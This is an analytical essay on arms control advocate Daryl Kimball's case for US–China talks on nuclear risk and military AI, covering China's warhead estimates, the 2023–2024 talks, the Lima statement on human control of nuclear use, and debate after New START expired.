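# Daryl Kimball's case for US–China talks on nuclear weapons and military AI

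## Kimball's argument and China's nuclear buildup

Daryl Kimball is the executive director of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington that wants nuclear-armed states to reduce and eventually give up their arsenals. The association publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*, comments on nuclear policy in the press and lobbies Congress. When the Trump administration concluded a nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, the group sent a memo to every congressional office within a day, according to its newsletter, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Since 2023 Kimball has argued that the United States and China need sustained official talks on the risk of nuclear war that also cover artificial intelligence in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

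Kimball holds no government post, but governments pay him some attention. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia and China arms control talks without preconditions at an Arms Control Association forum, as Kimball (2023) recounted that November in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In Zubenko's interview *A New Strategic Reality* (2026), Kimball told the Russian think tank PIR Center that a Chinese ambassador spent about an hour in 2019 asking him what the first Trump administration meant by a proposal for three-way talks, a question he could not answer.

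### The terms of the debate

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. Chinese officials also use the phrase for the whole US–China relationship. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert describes one school of thought in China that keeps to the nuclear meaning and another, widely influential among foreign policy practitioners, that treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many. The two countries' delegations can therefore agree to discuss strategic stability but bring quite different agendas. Risk reduction is a more modest aim. It uses hotlines, missile launch notices and similar measures to make accidental or mistaken war less likely without limiting the number of weapons.

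Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of its nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes in its 2026 yearbook that it is uncertain how far militaries have already built AI into NC3. "Human in the loop" means the principle that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

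China pledges no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. The United States makes no such pledge. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. China was never a party to it. China is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states, the P5: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Article VI obliges the treaty's members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and specifies no forum, so what China must do, and when, is open to dispute.

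### The size of China's arsenal

China has never published the number of its warheads, so every figure is an outside estimate. Kimball put the arsenal at under 200 warheads in 2000. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated about 500, while independent researchers estimated that up to 410 were available for use. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, a survey by the Federation of American Scientists, and Kimball cited that figure in early 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated about 620 in the federation's latest survey, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, published in July.

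SIPRI gave the same number in June, as Choi (2026) reported in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because SIPRI's tables summarise the federation's work. The federation's count is also not wholly independent of the Pentagon's, which was in the "low 600s" for 2024. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to silos that China is still bringing into service.

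Those silos account for much of the alarm in Washington. Since 2020 China has been building 320 of them in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. They are designed for solid-fuel intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which crews can launch more quickly than older liquid-fuel missiles. China is also adding 30 silos for liquid-fuel missiles elsewhere. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though that does not rule it out.

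The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That forecast appears to assume that the arsenal will keep growing as fast as it did from 2019 to 2023, but the Pentagon itself says production has since slowed. Its last three annual reports also omit an older projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035. American forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a level it has still not reached. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon habitually underestimates China's arsenal, and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China had exceeded every earlier estimate.

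Kimball told Zubenko that the number of these warheads that could hit the United States was in the "low hundreds". *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), by Kristensen and colleagues, includes a breakdown that can be used to check this figure.

| Delivery system | Warheads | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs for the three new silo fields | 150 | Continental United States |
| All other ICBMs | 259 | Continental United States |
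| Submarine missiles | 72 | North-western states, from northern Chinese waters |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 100 | Asia and US bases as far as Guam |
| Bombers | 20 | Regional |
| Warheads for systems not yet in service | 19 | |
| **Total** | **620** | |

Kimball's description, "low hundreds", fits the 259 warheads assigned to ICBMs outside the new silo fields, and he said the new silos were apparently still empty. Adding the 150 warheads attributed to those silos brings the total above 400, which is more than "low hundreds", but that 150 is also the least certain figure in the table. Very few of these weapons are normally ready to fire, because China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage and perhaps 34 on missiles. The federation's companion survey, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), puts the US stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed.

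### Kimball's reasoning

Kimball set out his case in November 2023, days after US and Chinese arms control officials had met in Washington. He argued that Beijing is responding to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration lowered the threshold for nuclear use and called for better means of destroying China's nuclear weapons. The Biden administration left those changes in place. In Kimball's view, China therefore wants a retaliatory force that could survive a US first strike, nuclear or conventional, in a war over Taiwan. The location of China's silo fields gives his argument some support. Kristensen and colleagues note that the fields are deep inland, out of range of American conventional cruise missiles.

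Kimball argues that the United States needs nothing new to respond to China's buildup. In 2013 the Pentagon concluded that the United States could cut deployed strategic weapons by up to one-third below New START levels, to somewhat over 1,000 warheads, and still deter any adversary. In *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START*, Kimball (2026) maintains that this conclusion still holds despite China's expansion. The Pentagon reached it before China began building the silo fields, so a sceptic will want a newer study. But the logic does not depend much on the size of China's force, because if the threat of losing its cities deters Beijing today, it should still deter Beijing when China has 1,000 warheads.

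Kimball then predicts that additions to the US arsenal would backfire by pushing China to speed up its own programme. I expect his critics to press hardest on this step, since China's arsenal more than doubled after 2019 even though New START held American deployments flat. Kimball can answer that Beijing watches capabilities such as missile defence and precision weapons more than warhead totals, and the Chinese expert at Brookings says much the same. But if warhead totals did not drive China's expansion, it is less obvious that a few hundred more American warheads would accelerate it.

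Kimball concludes that both governments need talks, and he criticizes China for refusing to negotiate. He wrote in 2023 that its growing arsenal means it can no longer stay out of arms control, and that its refusal is contrary to Article VI. In 2026 he told Zubenko that Trump and his team were right about China's duty to negotiate, which binds all of the P5. Beijing's position in 2023 was that its forces were far smaller than the American and Russian ones and that the time for talks had not come.

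### Damage limitation and the case for a larger US force

American planners have long wanted the nuclear force not only to retaliate but also to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, a requirement called damage limitation. Missile interceptors serve the same purpose because they can shoot down missiles that survive a US first strike. Under this requirement, the number of US warheads depends on the number of enemy targets. If planners assigned two warheads to each silo, in case one failed, China's 320 new silos would require 640 more US warheads, over a third of the number now deployed, whether or not every silo held a missile. If China built more silos, the United States would need still more warheads.

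In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Kimball and his colleague Xiaodon Liang also object that in a crisis, a government that expects its weapons to be destroyed on the ground has a reason to launch them early.

Supporters of a larger US force argue that an American president can credibly threaten limited nuclear use only if the enemy knows it would lose any larger exchange, according to the Arms Control Association's (2026) summary. China's buildup erodes that advantage. Many in Washington also worry about Russia and China acting together. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to fight several nuclear-armed adversaries at once, or to be attacked by one while its forces are busy with another. Robert Kadlec, a Pentagon official, told Congress in March 2026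 that US forces must be able to deter both Russia and China even during a major conventional war with one of them, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

In 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture, a bipartisan panel, responded to this worry with a list of options, which Kimball reviewed with Zubenko. The commissioners suggested putting more warheads on existing land-based and submarine missiles, and fitting each new Sentinel ICBM with several warheads. They also proposed larger orders of nuclear cruise missiles, B-21 bombers and Columbia-class submarines, and a study of whether some future ICBMs could move by road. Kimball estimates that the United States could add several hundred deployed warheads, conceivably a thousand or more, within about two to four years now that New START has lapsed.

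He objects partly to the cost. The commissioners gave no estimates, and he thinks their ideas would add hundreds of billions of dollars to a modernisation programme that already costs about a trillion over ten years. He called the road-mobile missile "fantastical". His main objection is that damage limitation would fail in practice. Once two countries of this size are in a full-scale nuclear war, each will be firing at empty silos and airfields, because the other will already have launched. He called a formula that requires ever more warheads for that purpose "madness".

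The strength of this reply depends on whether China could launch in time. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so a surprise attack might destroy many of them, though Kristensen and colleagues think it could not prevent some retaliation from missiles dispersed in mountain tunnels. They also think a surprise attack is unlikely, and a period of tension would give China time to arm its missiles. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing when it detects an incoming strike, before the warheads land. If so, it becomes more likely each year that a US strike would hit empty silos, as Kimball argues. His reply is weaker against Kadlec, who disclaimed any plan to fight and win a nuclear war. Kadlec worries that China might use its arsenal to deter the United States from resisting a quick conquest, and the futility of striking empty silos does not resolve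 that concern.

### Other explanations of China's motives

Chinese specialists largely share Kimball's view that the buildup is defensive. The expert at Brookings explains that China's small arsenal of the 1980s could hardly have survived a nuclear strike, so Beijing relied on secrecy. An attacker who did not know how many weapons China had could not be confident of destroying them all. Better American sensors eroded that protection. Missile defence alarms Chinese experts most, because a handful of interceptors might stop the few missiles that survived an American strike. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds in Chinese sources that leaders since the 1960s have sized the force according to whom they saw as the main adversary, and rejects the description of the buildup as a sprint to parity with Washington.

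Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the buildup has a single cause. Besides survival and missile defence, they mention improvements in the Russian and Indian arsenals, the wish to balance mobile missiles with silos, and national prestige. They see no evidence that China will match the United States, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. The Biden administration suggested a more threatening motive in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, warning that a larger arsenal could give Beijing new options for coercion in a regional conflict.

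The silos fit both the defensive and the coercive explanation, because a government that wants to make nuclear threats also needs a force that can survive a first strike. Low-yield weapons fit Kimball's account less well. The Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, which would suit its accurate regional missiles. Such warheads would do little to help China's long-range force survive an American attack and would be more useful in a limited war in Asia.

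Beijing has done little to resolve the question. On 27 November 2025 it issued a white paper on arms control, its most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, which the Arms Control Association analysed in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). The government reaffirmed no first use and said it was modernising its forces for its own security and "overall global strategic stability". It blamed Washington for seeking "absolute strategic superiority" and objected to missile defences and US plans to base intermediate-range missiles in Asia. It acknowledged work on early warning and "rapid response", which is consistent with launch on warning but does not confirm it. It gave little detail on why the arsenal has grown so fast, and repeated that the states with the largest arsenals bear a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm.

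China's no-first-use pledge is also somewhat ambiguous. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately in the past that a conventional attack on their nuclear forces could lead to nuclear retaliation. They nonetheless find little evidence that Beijing has abandoned the policy.

### The Pentagon's 2026 review

In March 2026 the Pentagon disclosed that it was reviewing US nuclear strategy. The review is smaller than a formal Nuclear Posture Review and is led by Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy. On 5 August, NBC News reported that Colby's draft emphasises shorter-range "tactical" weapons for a regional war with China or Russia (excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News*, 2026). *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also play down damage limitation. Hours after the NBC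 report, Colby told a conference in Omaha that he had "no announcement of any kind of change" and that the public would not see the review, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

American governments have traditionally refused to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China, meaning that each country could devastate the other and neither could prevent it. In Omaha, Colby came close to acknowledging it when he said that both sides have nuclear weapons and neither can "absolutely dominate". He argued that a president needs limited options proportionate to the stakes, because one who could choose only between surrender and catastrophe might balk. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that more tactical weapons would make an adversary less likely to consider using its own. Both men confirmed that the United States would keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

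Kimball welcomed the idea of dropping damage limitation but opposed adding tactical weapons. In the Arms Control Association statement, he and Liang wrote that without damage limitation, the Pentagon would have no plausible reason to enlarge the US arsenal in response to China's. They argued that more tactical weapons would signal an intention to use them, and that nobody can guarantee a nuclear exchange would stay small. They noted that the United States already has a low-yield submarine warhead and an adjustable gravity bomb, with new cruise missiles on the way. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a limited nuclear war, so Correll's confidence and Kimball's fear are both untested.

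Congress may accept the half that Kimball dislikes and reject the other. It has already funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines, and a Senate committee has recommended new air- and ground-launched tactical weapons. Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter on 24 November to drop the tactical plans (Wilkins 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*). Kimball and Liang think ending damage limitation would also make talks with Beijing easier, but in August they wrote that they had seen no meaningful step by the Trump administration to start sustained negotiations.

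## The talks of 2023 and 2024: Washington, Woodside, Geneva and Lima

### Sullivan's offer

On 2 June 2023, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) offered Russia and China talks without preconditions. He said Russia was abandoning agreements it had signed, while China had never joined such talks and would neither disclose the size of its forces nor notify the United States of missile launches. He also said Beijing was unwilling to "compartmentalize", meaning to keep nuclear talks going despite the two governments' other disputes.

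His concrete proposals were for all of the P5. He suggested starting with advance notice of missile launches, which he called a small step, and hoped it would build momentum for harder ones: a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, crisis hotlines between the five capitals, and openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets. He also said that the United States did not need more weapons than Russia and China combined. But any limits the United States accepted after New START would depend on the size of China's buildup, so China's absence would also complicate a deal with Russia.

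Kimball (2023) welcomed the speech in a statement the same day, *On NSA Advisor Jake Sullivan's Address at the ACA's Annual Meeting*. He also asked Biden to declare that the United States would not enlarge its deployed strategic arsenal for the foreseeable future, and to press China, France and Britain to freeze theirs. According to a report carried by the Deccan Herald, early success with China was unlikely because Chinese officials had so far refused even to discuss limits. Sullivan then met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Malta in September and in Washington in October. Kimball thought those meetings had opened the way to the arms control session that followed.

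### The Washington meeting of 6 November 2023

Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, in Washington. US officials called it the first such session since the Obama administration, according to Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*. But Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, dates the previous one to 2018, when officials exchanged views on nuclear policy in Beijing. Kimball had told Reuters on 2 November that breakthroughs were unlikely, as the Arms Control Association (2023) noted in its newsletter.

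Both governments called the discussion candid and in-depth but gave different accounts of its subject. The State Department said it had stressed the importance of Chinese nuclear transparency and of practical measures to reduce strategic risks, including in outer space. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the P5, nuclear security, export controls, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, outer space and "regular arms control", probably a translation of the Chinese term for conventional arms. The list does not include China's own warheads or silos.

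A senior US official told Reuters the next day that it was constructive to have met at all, but declined to call the talks substantive because that "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred". The Chinese delegation had told the Americans nothing new about its forces or doctrine, and the two sides set no date for another meeting. Participants similarly described the meeting to Kimball as wide-ranging and positive in tone, but with little real exchange. He thought this unsurprising for a first meeting.

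Sun's silence may partly reflect who attended the talks. Zhao (2024), in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*, argues that such talks will stay largely symbolic until Chinese defence officials, and ideally military officers, join the diplomats. The foreign ministry does not run the missile programme and may have had little authority to discuss it. Lewis (2023), in *China–US talks offer optimism at bleak time for arms control*, was more hopeful than the American official. She expected the two governments to work on transparency and risk reduction and leave aside weapons numbers and inspections. By that standard, a polite first meeting was a reasonable start.

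### The steps Kimball proposed

Kimball's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "The U.S. and China re-engage on arms control. What may come next", appeared on 15 November, the day Biden and Xi met in California. He called the Washington session a "modest yet important breakthrough" and urged the two presidents to direct their officials towards concrete measures. He took several of these from Sullivan's speech and added two more, on cyberattacks and a freeze.

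The simplest measure was launch notification. A government that plans to test a ballistic missile tells the others beforehand, so that their radar and satellite crews do not mistake the test for an attack. Russia has such agreements with both the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. A P5 agreement would close that gap.

On artificial intelligence, Kimball wanted more than a promise to keep a human in the loop. He proposed technical discussions on how to ban or limit AI, especially the most advanced deep learning models, so that nuclear use stays effectively under human control. As the Deccan Herald report explains, AI can help detect an incoming attack, but by speeding up decisions it can also leave less time to make them, and a president might learn too late that the warning rested on bad data. A human could therefore give the order without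 having effective control over the decision. To reduce that danger, the governments would have to agree, in more detail than a one-sentence pledge allows, on what AI may do before a warning reaches the president.

Kimball also wanted the two governments to work towards an understanding that neither would use cyberattacks to interfere with another state's NC3. A government that found intruders in its command networks during a crisis could not easily tell whether they were spying or preparing to disable its forces, and it might launch early for fear of losing the ability to launch. Such a promise would be hard to police, because to prove a violation, a government would have to reveal what it had found in its most secret systems.

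Kimball thought China might be most willing to discuss openness about doctrine, since Beijing is proud of its no-first-use pledge and objects to the American refusal to make one. He thought Sullivan, in calling for transparency, wanted something more demanding, a common system for reporting how many weapons each state holds, which China has long resisted.

Zhao explains why even discussing doctrine would be difficult. China wants the United States either to adopt no first use towards it or to accept mutual vulnerability, and would take either as a sign that Washington does not intend to coerce it with nuclear threats. American officials fear that China would exploit such a promise to attack vital US interests with non-nuclear weapons. They also want to keep the option of nuclear first use in case China invades Taiwan. Zhao suggests starting by discussing what would make any state's no-first-use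 pledge believable, without naming a country. One possible test is whether the state keeps vulnerable weapons on fast missiles close to a likely war zone.

The freeze was the most ambitious step, and Kimball placed it "further down the road". Washington and Moscow would propose that China, France and Britain stop enlarging their nuclear stockpiles. In return, Washington and Moscow would stay within their existing limits on strategic nuclear weapons, even after New START expired, and try in good faith to negotiate deeper cuts.

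From Beijing's point of view, this was a poor bargain. Chinese officials had said they would join arms control only after the United States and Russia made deeper cuts, and Kimball was offering only an effort to negotiate those cuts. By his own comparison, the American and Russian arsenals were each about nine times the size of China's. China would have had to stop its buildup before finishing its new silo fields. It would also have been hard to verify that China had stopped, because it publishes no warhead numbers.

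### Woodside and Geneva

Days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they would pledge not to use AI in controlling nuclear warheads. Kimball mentioned similar reports in his article. The presidents announced no such pledge at the summit, although Zhao notes that the idea had considerable support in Chinese policy circles.

They agreed instead to hold government talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety, and does not mention nuclear weapons in connection with the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" because neither government had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

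Kimball had also asked the presidents to continue the arms control dialogue. The White House listed arms control and non-proliferation among the subjects for further working-level consultations, along with maritime issues and the Asia-Pacific. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions the AI talks but not arms control. It records two of Xi's complaints, about American arms for Taiwan and about export controls on technology. The Arms Control Association reported that both presidents had confirmed that the arms control talks would continue, though Beijing had not said so publicly.

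The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

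The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, most likely because their agendas did not match. China objected mainly to export controls, which Biden's team did not intend to lift. In November 2024 the team was still urging the incoming Trump administration to keep them, according to WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Even so, both governments later called their dialogue on AI candid and constructive, and each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

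### China suspends the arms control talks

The arms control talks had stalled well before China announced their suspension. In January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). In April Stewart was still trying to start risk reduction consultations, as the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) reported.

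Unofficial contacts continued in March, when experts from both countries met in Shanghai without government representatives. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory who still advises the leadership, headed the Chinese group. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) reports that the Chinese assured the Americans that China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and was not seeking parity. But one long-standing Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone.

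On 17 July Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that China would "hold off discussion" of a new round of consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, treats this as confirmation that Beijing had rejected the American offer of a follow-up to the November meeting. Lin said that the responsibility lay fully with Washington (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). But he said China remained ready to communicate on arms control on the basis of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation" (Asia News Network, *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US*, 2024).

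State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued, and that this increased the risk of an arms race, according to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024). Kimball responded that the United States, Russia and China all have obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to DZRH's *China says it has halted arms control talks with US over Taiwan*. He had made the same argument in 2023, based on Article VI of the treaty.

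Kulacki doubts arms sales were the whole reason. Lin had also mentioned other American actions that damaged trust, which Kulacki takes to include tariffs, limits on technology, and increased military activity near China. He thinks the Chinese delegation left Washington in November 2023 having seen no sign that the United States would give up "strategic competition", and that the gloomy reports from Shanghai probably influenced the leadership too. The leadership deliberates in secret, so this is informed conjecture. But it fits the timing better than arms sales alone, since the United States was already selling arms to Taiwan when Sun flew to Washington.

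### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan called this an important first step, and WUTC reported that it was China's first such statement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that Beijing had previously resisted making one publicly, whereas a Biden administration memorandum had set out the American position in October.

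The Arms Control Association called the text a joint statement, but each government published its own version. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, closely matches the American wording and includes the White House's second sentence, on the need for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. The main Chinese readout, the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI. Beijing evidently accepted both sentences but gave the one on military AI less prominence.

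The nuclear sentence covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It leaves out the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that might recommend a response, and AI in conventional weapons. It does not mention AI, but the surrounding paragraph implies the connection, and news reports such as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) made it explicit. Neither government defined human control or said how the other could verify it, and the other three members of the P5 were not involved.

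According to the Arms Control Association (2024), the two sides did not discuss how to implement the principle or what safeguards would prevent a violation. The association considered a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and Kimball had asked for more a year earlier. Zhao had argued in early 2024 that even a general principle would be useful, because once China's leaders endorse one in public, lower-ranking officials and experts can work on the details. They could, for example, discuss fail-safe mechanisms or run simulations that show decision-makers where AI advice goes wrong. Such work would have been close to the technical talks Kimball wanted, but Biden had about two months left in office.

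### Kimball's list at the end of 2024

| What Kimball proposed in November 2023 | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Continued arms control dialogue | One meeting, then suspension by China |
| Launch notification across the P5 | No agreement; China gave Washington notice of one missile test, in September 2024 |
| Technical talks on limiting AI in nuclear command | A general principle, with no talks on how to apply it |
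| Understanding on cyberattacks against NC3 | None |
| Openness about doctrine and holdings | No new Chinese disclosure in the official talks |
| Freeze on Chinese, French and British stockpiles | None |

China's refusal better explains the first two rows. Launch notices don't limit weapons, and China already exchanges them with Russia, so it can hardly object to them in principle. Washington had set no preconditions, and Beijing left Washington's ideas unanswered for months before it cited Taiwan as its reason for refusing. Xi then endorsed a nuclear principle at Lima while the dispute over Taiwan continued and the arms control talks were still suspended, so Beijing could separate nuclear issues from Taiwan when it wanted to.

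American policy did more to block progress on doctrine. Washington asked China to explain its buildup but was reluctant to accept no first use or mutual vulnerability, the subjects that mattered most to Beijing. Its military announcements also undercut Sullivan's message of restraint. Ten days before Stewart met Sun, the Pentagon announced a new gravity bomb, the B61-13. The Arms Control Association reported that its yield was about 360 kilotons, compared with 50 for the model then in production. The Pentagon said it would build correspondingly fewer of the smaller bombs, so the stockpile would not grow. But it wanted the new bomb for hardened and large-area military targets, which was unlikely to reassure a government worried about a first strike. In June 2024, a year after Sullivan had argued that the United States did not need to outnumber its rivals, the administration said it might have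 to deploy more strategic weapons.

It is harder to blame either government for the failure to agree on a freeze or a cyber understanding. In his speech, Sullivan had called for new guardrails in cyberspace, but he had neither specifically promised to leave NC3 alone nor proposed a freeze. By the Lima meeting, Biden was accusing China of cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and Xi was denying there was any evidence. China would very probably have rejected a freeze on the terms Kimball suggested, but the United States does not appear to have proposed one.

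China's refusal accounts for more of the gap over the whole list, because none of the other steps could get far without regular meetings. It is uncertain whether a different American offer would have brought China back. Washington could have tested this by offering to discuss no first use in return for launch notices and a second meeting, but there is no public sign that it did.

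## Who should negotiate after New START

### Russia's offer and the end of the treaty

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, New START had just over a year left and China had not resumed the arms control talks it suspended in 2024. Trump said he wanted "denuclearization" talks with both Russia and China. Besides its warhead limit, the treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers (missile silos, missile trucks, submarine tubes and bombers), including those not in service, according to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. In the 2010s inspectors made 18 visits a year to check the numbers. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 but said it would still observe the limits.

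Trump and Vladimir Putin planned to discuss arms control in Alaska in August 2025, but their meeting ended before they reached the subject. On 22 September Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" (Kimball 2026, *On Nuclear Disarmament*), but the White House never formally replied. The Arms Control Association had suggested the same idea in 2022 and 2023. New START had taken about 18 months to negotiate, and Kimball expected a successor to take longer, so he wanted a standstill in the meantime.

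New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump posted that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally observing New START's limits for six months, and the Kremlin confirmed the discussion. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Moscow would respect the limits only as long as Washington did. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of no informal agreement. Kimball warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and Russia could now enlarge their deployed strategic arsenals for the first time in more than 35 years.

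Kimball offered Zubenko several explanations for Trump's silence, calling them "informed speculation". Trump had appointed his arms control officials late and relied on a small circle of advisers, many of them long-standing critics of New START. He may also have disliked extending a treaty that Barack Obama had signed. Kimball thought the strongest concern, shared by Republican and Democratic defence experts, was how to account for China.

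### Washington's case for including China

The day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, made a fuller argument on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. He said that limits designed for Russia alone no longer allowed the United States to protect both itself and its allies. He also objected that the treaty left out Russia's tactical nuclear weapons and some of its newer systems. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, also argues that Trump was right to let the treaty lapse, because the United States could soon face two nuclear peers.

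This is a reasonable argument against another long treaty with Russia alone, at least for anyone who thinks China's buildup requires a larger American force. It is less persuasive against a one-year standstill. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate of China's arsenal rose by only about 20 warheads between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States, which would leave Washington dealing with both buildups at once. But Putin offered to keep only the numerical limits, and without inspections American officials would have had less assurance that Russia was complying.

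The administration was also inconsistent about the form of talks. In January Trump told the *New York Times* that he would like China in a treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". In February Yeaw said the United States had proposed "multilateral strategic stability talks". According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), DiNanno did not say where such talks would take place or what each government would gain from them.

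China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told DiNanno the same day that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He said Russia and the United States must cut their arsenals first, and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. A foreign ministry spokesman called the American demand "neither fair nor reasonable", according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought Beijing had little reason to give way. He said some countries might see China's military growth as a useful counterweight after American actions against Venezuela and Iran and Trump's demands over Greenland.

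A three-way treaty would also have to set a limit for China. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would allow China to more than double its arsenal. Under a much lower limit, Beijing would have to accept permanent inferiority.

### Kimball's two sets of talks

Kimball would prefer the United States to negotiate with Russia and China separately but at the same time. Washington and Moscow would work on a framework covering strategic, intermediate-range and tactical weapons, and missile defence, while Washington and Beijing would hold regular talks on risk reduction and arms control. On 4 February, in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, Kimball (2026) urged Trump to make China a serious offer of "bilateral (not trilateral) talks". He thought the November 2023 meeting between Mallory Stewart and Sun Xiaobo showed that Beijing would at least explore the idea.

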